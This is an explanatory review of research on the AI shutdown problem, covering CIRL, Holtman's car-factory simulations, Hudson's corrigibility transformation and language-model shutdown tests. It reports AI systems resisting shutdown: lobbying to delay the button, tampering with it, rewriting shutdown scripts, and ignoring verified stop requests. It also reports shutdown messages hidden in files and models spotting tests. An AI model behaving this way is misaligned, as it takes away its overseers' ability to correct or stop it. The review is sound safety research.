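Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens when the robot is uncertain but its programmers have made an error. The game is part of a wider framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The robot doesn't know the risky action's value, but it can learn from the human's orders. In 10% of cases, however, the programmers have got a sign wrong, and the robot believes the two possible values are 2 and 54.

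Both of those are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. It is still uncertain, but every possibility it considers favours the same action. In 5% of all cases the action is really worth −50, so the human loses 2.5 on average from these cases. Since the human can never gain more than 2, they are better off without the robot, however they give orders. A shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to take it.

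Carey then tries several repairs:

- If the programmers hard-wire the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. The expected result rises to 0.9.
- If the robot can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can give it a shutdown order, the faulty version takes that route, and the expected result is negative again.
- A large reward for shutting down makes the correct version shut down as well, so the human gets nothing.
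- Utility indifference leaves the robot avoiding the button whenever this brings even a trivial gain, like the chess robot that would take its button apart to win one more game.

Carey's underlying objection is that the guarantee for uncertain agents assumes they have the right probabilities over what people might want. But people need a shutdown button most when the designers have made a mistake that nothing else has caught. An agent uncertain about everything that could matter would be safer, but he thinks the calculations are intractable, and any shortcut could bring back the error.

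Uncertainty also has less predictable effects when the human and the AI system know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that giving either side more information can make the system defer to the human more often or less often.

The two ways out are compatible. Benavoli and colleagues treat the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which an AI system assists a human, with a yes-or-no shutdown instruction attached to each possible act, and they argue that a safe system needs both uncertainty and incomplete preferences. Carey would rather rely on less, and wants systems that follow shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works, even if the programmers have made mistakes in the goal and the probabilities. His examples show that the module must obey the order and also keep a faulty robot from taking a route where the order can't reach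 it.

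## Testing a combined function on simulated and trained agents

Carey's preferred safeguard, a small module that somebody has verified, still leaves the job of verifying it, and the same goes for any candidate U. A tester can begin with one check for each requirement:

| Requirement | What the tester sets up | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down after a press | Presses at different times, with shutdown payoffs from very low to very high | The agent carries on working |
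| 2. Don't prevent a press | A way to block the button that loses some work, with a low payoff or a windfall | The agent gives up work to make a press less likely |
| 3. Don't cause a press | A way to provoke a press that loses some work, with a high payoff or a setback; also a coin toss that the agent can link to the button | The agent gives up work to make a press more likely, or builds the link |
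| 4. Build only obedient successors | Two possible successors, the cheaper of which ignores the button | The agent builds the cheaper one |
| 5. Otherwise maximize U_N | The same job with and without a button | The agent works worse when there is a button, although nobody has pressed it |

The tester has to vary the payoff because a single value can pass by luck, as 95 did for a chess robot that lost two games by interfering. They should also vary how easy it is to interfere, since easier interference leaves fewer safe payoffs.

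An agent's actions give the clearest evidence of a preference about its shutdown button when they lose it work. If blocking the button is free, an indifferent agent may block it anyway, because the two options tie. An agent that gives up games to block the button must have a reason. A free option is still worth offering many times, since an agent that takes it every time probably has a preference too weak to show when blocking loses it something.

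No single check is enough, because the correction term passes every check on payoffs, setbacks and windfalls and fails only when the tester offers the agent the cheaper successor or the coin toss.

### A car factory that lobbies

Holtman wrote a simulator that puts an agent in charge of a car factory for 25 steps. In each step the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. By default, people press the button at the end of the sixth step, but the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

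The agent predicts the future by running a copy of the simulated world. It doesn't learn anything, so its behaviour follows from its rewards and the quality of training doesn't affect it.

With these rewards, a step is worth 20 before the press and 10 after it, so the agent lobbies for a later press. Holtman then changed the reward for electric cars built after the press, which serves as the shutdown payoff. Each lobbying action could move the press by 0.6 of a step.

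| Reward per electric car after the press | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Lobbied for a later press from the first step |
| 1.0 | Lobbied for a later press from the second step |
| 1.5 | Lobbied for a later press from the fourth step |
| 2.0 | Built petrol cars until the press and never lobbied |
| 2.5 | Lobbied for an earlier press from the fourth step |
| 3.0 and 3.5 | Lobbied for an earlier press from the first step |

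When each electric car is worth 2.0, ten of them earn 20, the same as ten petrol cars, so the agent gains nothing by changing when the button is pressed. Holtman tested values half a point apart, but the factory's rules imply a narrow safe range around 2.0. At 1.9, delaying the press by one step would gain at most 10 × 0.1 = 1, while lobbying would lose one petrol car, worth 2, so the agent would not lobby. But if one lobbying action could delay the press by five steps, it would gain about 3.7 even after Holtman's discount for later rewards, and the agent would lobby.

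Holtman also varied the lobbying power while keeping the original reward of 1 for electric cars. The agent lobbied at every power above zero. With a power of 0.5, it lobbied from the first step, and people still eventually pressed the button. With a power of 5, it lobbied in only about one in five steps, and people never pressed it. Counting lobbying actions would therefore make the most effective manipulator look like one of the better-behaved agents. A safer test compares when the press happens with when it would have happened without the agent's influence.

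Holtman's correction layer gives the agent the same kind of bonus and penalty as the correction term, all at once, at the step when people press the button. At all five lobbying powers that Holtman tried, from 0.2 to 5, the agent with this layer built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones.

Holtman proves that a fuller version of the design meets all five requirements in a large class of simulated worlds. He also simulated worlds where the layer can fail. In one, a magical cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the correction, in effect offering it a cheaper successor. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six, then lobbied to postpone the button press. After Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent turned down 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006.

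A larger penalty would raise the price further, but the agent might then divert much of the factory's output into protecting its reward function from giant meteorites. An attacker could also get two cars from the agent by threatening to alter the function, even if the threat was not very credible.

In another simulation, the agent could press or disable its own button, and doing so could change the factory's output for that step. The agent left the button alone if tampering lowered output by 1%, was indifferent if tampering had no effect on output, and tampered if doing so raised output by 1%. Holtman proposes building the agent and the button so that tampering always takes substantial resources.

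### Paying the agent as if it had refused

Holtman's simulations show what a perfect planner would do with a given reward function. But developers usually have to train their agents, and a trained agent may never discover the best way to earn its reward. Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (revised August 2026) includes experiments on trained agents.

Hudson first lets the agent refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, at no loss, so it has no reason to spend effort blocking the signal. Hudson then scores each action by the expected value, under the original goal, of taking that action and refusing updates. The agent receives this score whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts.

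Suppose an agent is crossing a room to reach a target and has to pass a spot where its operators will probably shut it down. It can take a detour to disable the signal first. With invented scores and a bonus of 1, its options are:

| Route | Response to a shutdown signal | Original score | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Straight | Accept | 1 | 11 |
| Detour | Refuse | 9 | 9 |
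| Detour | Accept | 9 | 10 |

The agent goes straight under both goals, but it refuses under the original goal and accepts under the transformed one. With the transformed goal, it considers only the score for its current action, so it gains nothing by protecting later scores. It can still choose routes with distant benefits because the prediction already includes them.

The transformed agent has no reason to build the arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails, because its score is calculated as if it refuses the press. But like an agent with the correction term, it plans as if no shutdown will come. Hudson also notes that the method doesn't discourage the agent from blocking updates when doing so loses it nothing, and recommends designing the update channel so that disrupting it loses the agent at least a little.

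Hudson adds a penalty that outweighs anything the agent could gain by creating a successor that resists updates. This assumes the designer already has a list of the actions that create such successors. Hudson suggests approximating the list in the short term with actions that train a neural network on a goal that isn't corrigible, and leaves a full definition to later work. The experiments don't include a choice between an obedient successor and one that takes fewer resources to create.

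### Two small worlds for trained agents

Hudson's first experiment is a more complicated version of the crossing. The agent earns a reward of 32 for reaching a target, minus a penalty for each step, and has to pass two tiles that each have a 90% chance of shutting it down. Only one tile is the operators' official shutdown channel. Each tile has its own button that disables it. The agent should disable the unofficial tile, leave the official one working, and accept a shutdown if the official signal comes.

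Hudson compared five ways of training the agent. Standard training rewarded it only for the task. Two versions added a reward of 2 or 128 for accepting an official shutdown. A fourth took away its ability to refuse, and the fifth used the transformation with a bonus of 8. Hudson trained 64 agents in each way. These are the results when both tiles were working at the start:

| Training | Disabled the official tile | Refused an official shutdown | Accepted an official shutdown | Reached the target |
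|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.3% | 87.5% |
| Small reward for accepting | 10.9% | 78.1% | 6.3% | 85.9% |
| Large reward for accepting | 10.9% | 75.0% | 9.4% | 85.9% |
| Unable to refuse | 62.5% | 0% | 0% | 48.4% |
| Transformation | 3.1% | 0% | 89.1% | 10.9% |

The shutdown signal came only 90% of the time, and the transformed agents accepted a shutdown almost every time it did. When nobody could send an official signal, they all reached the target.

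The agents that couldn't refuse show the blocking incentive most clearly. They obeyed any official signal that reached them, so most took a detour to block it. In the version where the unofficial tile was already off, 79.7% disabled the official tile. Forcing an agent to obey a press therefore gives it a reason to prevent the press, as in the plain switch with a low payoff.

The result for the large reward is harder to interpret. A perfect planner would accept a shutdown worth 128 instead of refusing it to reach a target worth 32. If no signal came, it would keep stepping back onto the tile until one did. The trained agents did neither, and three-quarters of them refused. Their training started with examples in which the agent always refused, followed by 1,024 rounds of practice, and they probably hadn't learned how much more they could earn by accepting. A tester who saw only these runs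 might wrongly conclude that a large shutdown payoff doesn't make an agent seek shutdown.

The transformation's bonus of 8 worked much better than the reward of 128, perhaps because of when the agent receives it. The agent gets the bonus every time it chooses the accepting version of an action, even if no signal comes, but gets the reward only after it has accepted a shutdown.

In the second experiment, the agent earns 1 for every piece of fruit it picks. Some unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it usually triggers an update that makes the agent pick only ripe fruit from then on. Hudson wanted the agent to pick fruit whether or not it was supervised, and to accept the update when it came. Hudson trained 32 agents with each training method and tested them in worlds where fruit covered 60%, 40% or 20% of the tiles.

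Agents with standard training accepted the update in about 5% of runs and refused it in nearly all the rest. Transformed agents accepted it in 95% to 98% of runs. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was most plentiful, they picked an average of 0.3 supervised fruits, compared with 7.8 after standard training. They also picked fewer ripe fruits, 5.4 compared with 8.1, partly because in some runs they were updated and no longer counted as the original agent.

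Where fruit was plentiful, the agents with a large reward for updating accepted in 96% of runs, nearly as often as the transformed agents, but where it was scarce they accepted in only 74%. According to Hudson's main text, these agents often passed over a ripe fruit next to them and looked for a supervised one to get themselves updated, as agents with a pressing incentive would in this world. According to the appendix, however, the experiment did not demonstrate the strongest form of this behaviour, in which the agent heads for a supervised fruit as fast as it can. The evidence for the pressing incentive in trained agents is therefore weaker than the evidence for the blocking incentive.

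### Why language models are a different kind of test

Hudson also described the transformed goal to language models in their prompts, and the models were then much less likely to disable a monitor that could shut them down.

Such an experiment can't show whether a particular U works, because nobody writes a U_N or a U_S for a language model. Developers train the model on text, examples and rewards for many kinds of task, and its balance between finishing a task and stopping results from that training. A tester can't set its shutdown payoff to 95 or calculate its work value to predict what it should do.

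The tester can change the situation instead, by rewording the instructions, leaving more or less of the task to finish, or giving the model access to its own shutdown mechanism. A model that always stops when asked might be indifferent to shutdown, or it might have a strong habit of following instructions, which a more important task could overcome. These experiments are still useful because people already use such systems.

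### What the instructions change

In the maths test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, Grok 4 was the only model that usually kept avoiding shutdown after the prompt told it to comply. But Thorstad reports that it too responded to the wording of its instructions, resisting in 67% of runs when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and in 2% when it said shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

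*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used a similar test to find out why models resist shutdown. It counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. Without advance warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. In some of the others, it tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. When the prompt warned that a shutdown might come and told the model to allow it, compliance rose to 84%. When the prompt also ranked shutdown above the maths and explained how to comply, compliance rose to 100%.

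Compliance stayed at 100% when the prompt added that the operators would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. The same instructions removed the resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each.

In a control experiment, the team asked the three models to shut down only after they had submitted their answers, and they always did. A chess robot with no games left would have no reason to avoid shutdown, but a system that valued its own survival still would. This suggests that the models were trying to finish the task. The team doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival, and warns that resistance could return in a modified version of the test.

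A commenter on the post argued that the clearer instructions had not removed the models' reason to resist, and that a model still recognizes that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal but gives more weight to an explicit order. One of the researchers replied that a model might have a drive to finish its current task without a general drive to preserve itself, and that this was enough to explain the results.

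Both accounts fit the data, and the argument that agents would resist shutdown does not depend on a survival drive. But the commenter's account is more worrying for designers, because an order that outweighs a few maths problems might not outweigh a much larger task.

Newer models show the same sensitivity to instructions. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in October, disabled its shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. That fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

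Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested a larger model in the same family. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but had no control over its findings.

### Whether the request is genuine

In the 2015 model, the agent does not have to verify that a button press is real. A language model, however, receives a shutdown request as text, which anyone able to add text to its input could have written. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026), whose authors include Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and let the model stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the sender's digital signature.

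They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and real conversations between developers and coding agents (SWE-chat). They inserted each of six shutdown messages at ten different points, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on real conversations.

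Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check. In some of these they hid a shutdown message in files or query results that the agent read during its work, where the right response was to ignore it. The results for command-line tasks were:

| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without signature check | Stopped for a hidden message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
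| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, Gemini usually stops when told to, but it also obeys shutdown messages that somebody has hidden in a file. Qwen often fails to stop when told to, but it resists hidden messages well. A test that measures only how often a model stops would therefore give high scores to models that anyone can switch off. The check reduced failures to stop for most models, and for Fable 5 they fell from 23% to none.

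Some models carried on even after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, which accounted for 61% of the failures to stop in the developer conversations. In about a quarter of the failures in those conversations, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Kimi was once warned that its budget was almost gone and ordered to stop, but it took this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". However, a stated reason may not be the real cause, and the models gave no reason in half of the failures on software repairs.

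Most models that failed to stop on the two benchmarks issued the next command without explicitly refusing. A monitor that checked only for explicit refusals would have missed most of these cases.

### Tests that the model recognizes

A model that realizes it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro often recognized the shutdown test as a test, and advises caution in interpreting the result. Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily make a model look safer, because a model that treats the shutdown as a puzzle may resist if it thinks the tester wants it to find a way round. Google DeepMind found that in a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When the prompt had warned it about the shutdown, it wondered this in 89% of the runs where it still didn't comply.

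Using recorded work makes the tests harder to recognize. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. With the shutdown request included, their estimates averaged 0.95 for software repairs, 0.98 for command-line tasks, and 0.79 for developer conversations. Transcripts of genuine use averaged 0.81, so these judges rated the developer conversations much like ordinary use. Their ratings don't measure what the tested models themselves noticed.

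ShutdownMod covers the first requirement but not the second or third, because the model can't influence whether the request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant. They suggest following Schlatter and colleagues in putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where the agent could tamper with it. Biyani and colleagues also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, and a model that had picked up a different goal in training might resist more. Clearer instructions might do less to stop such a model, since its reason for continuing wouldn't come from the instructions.
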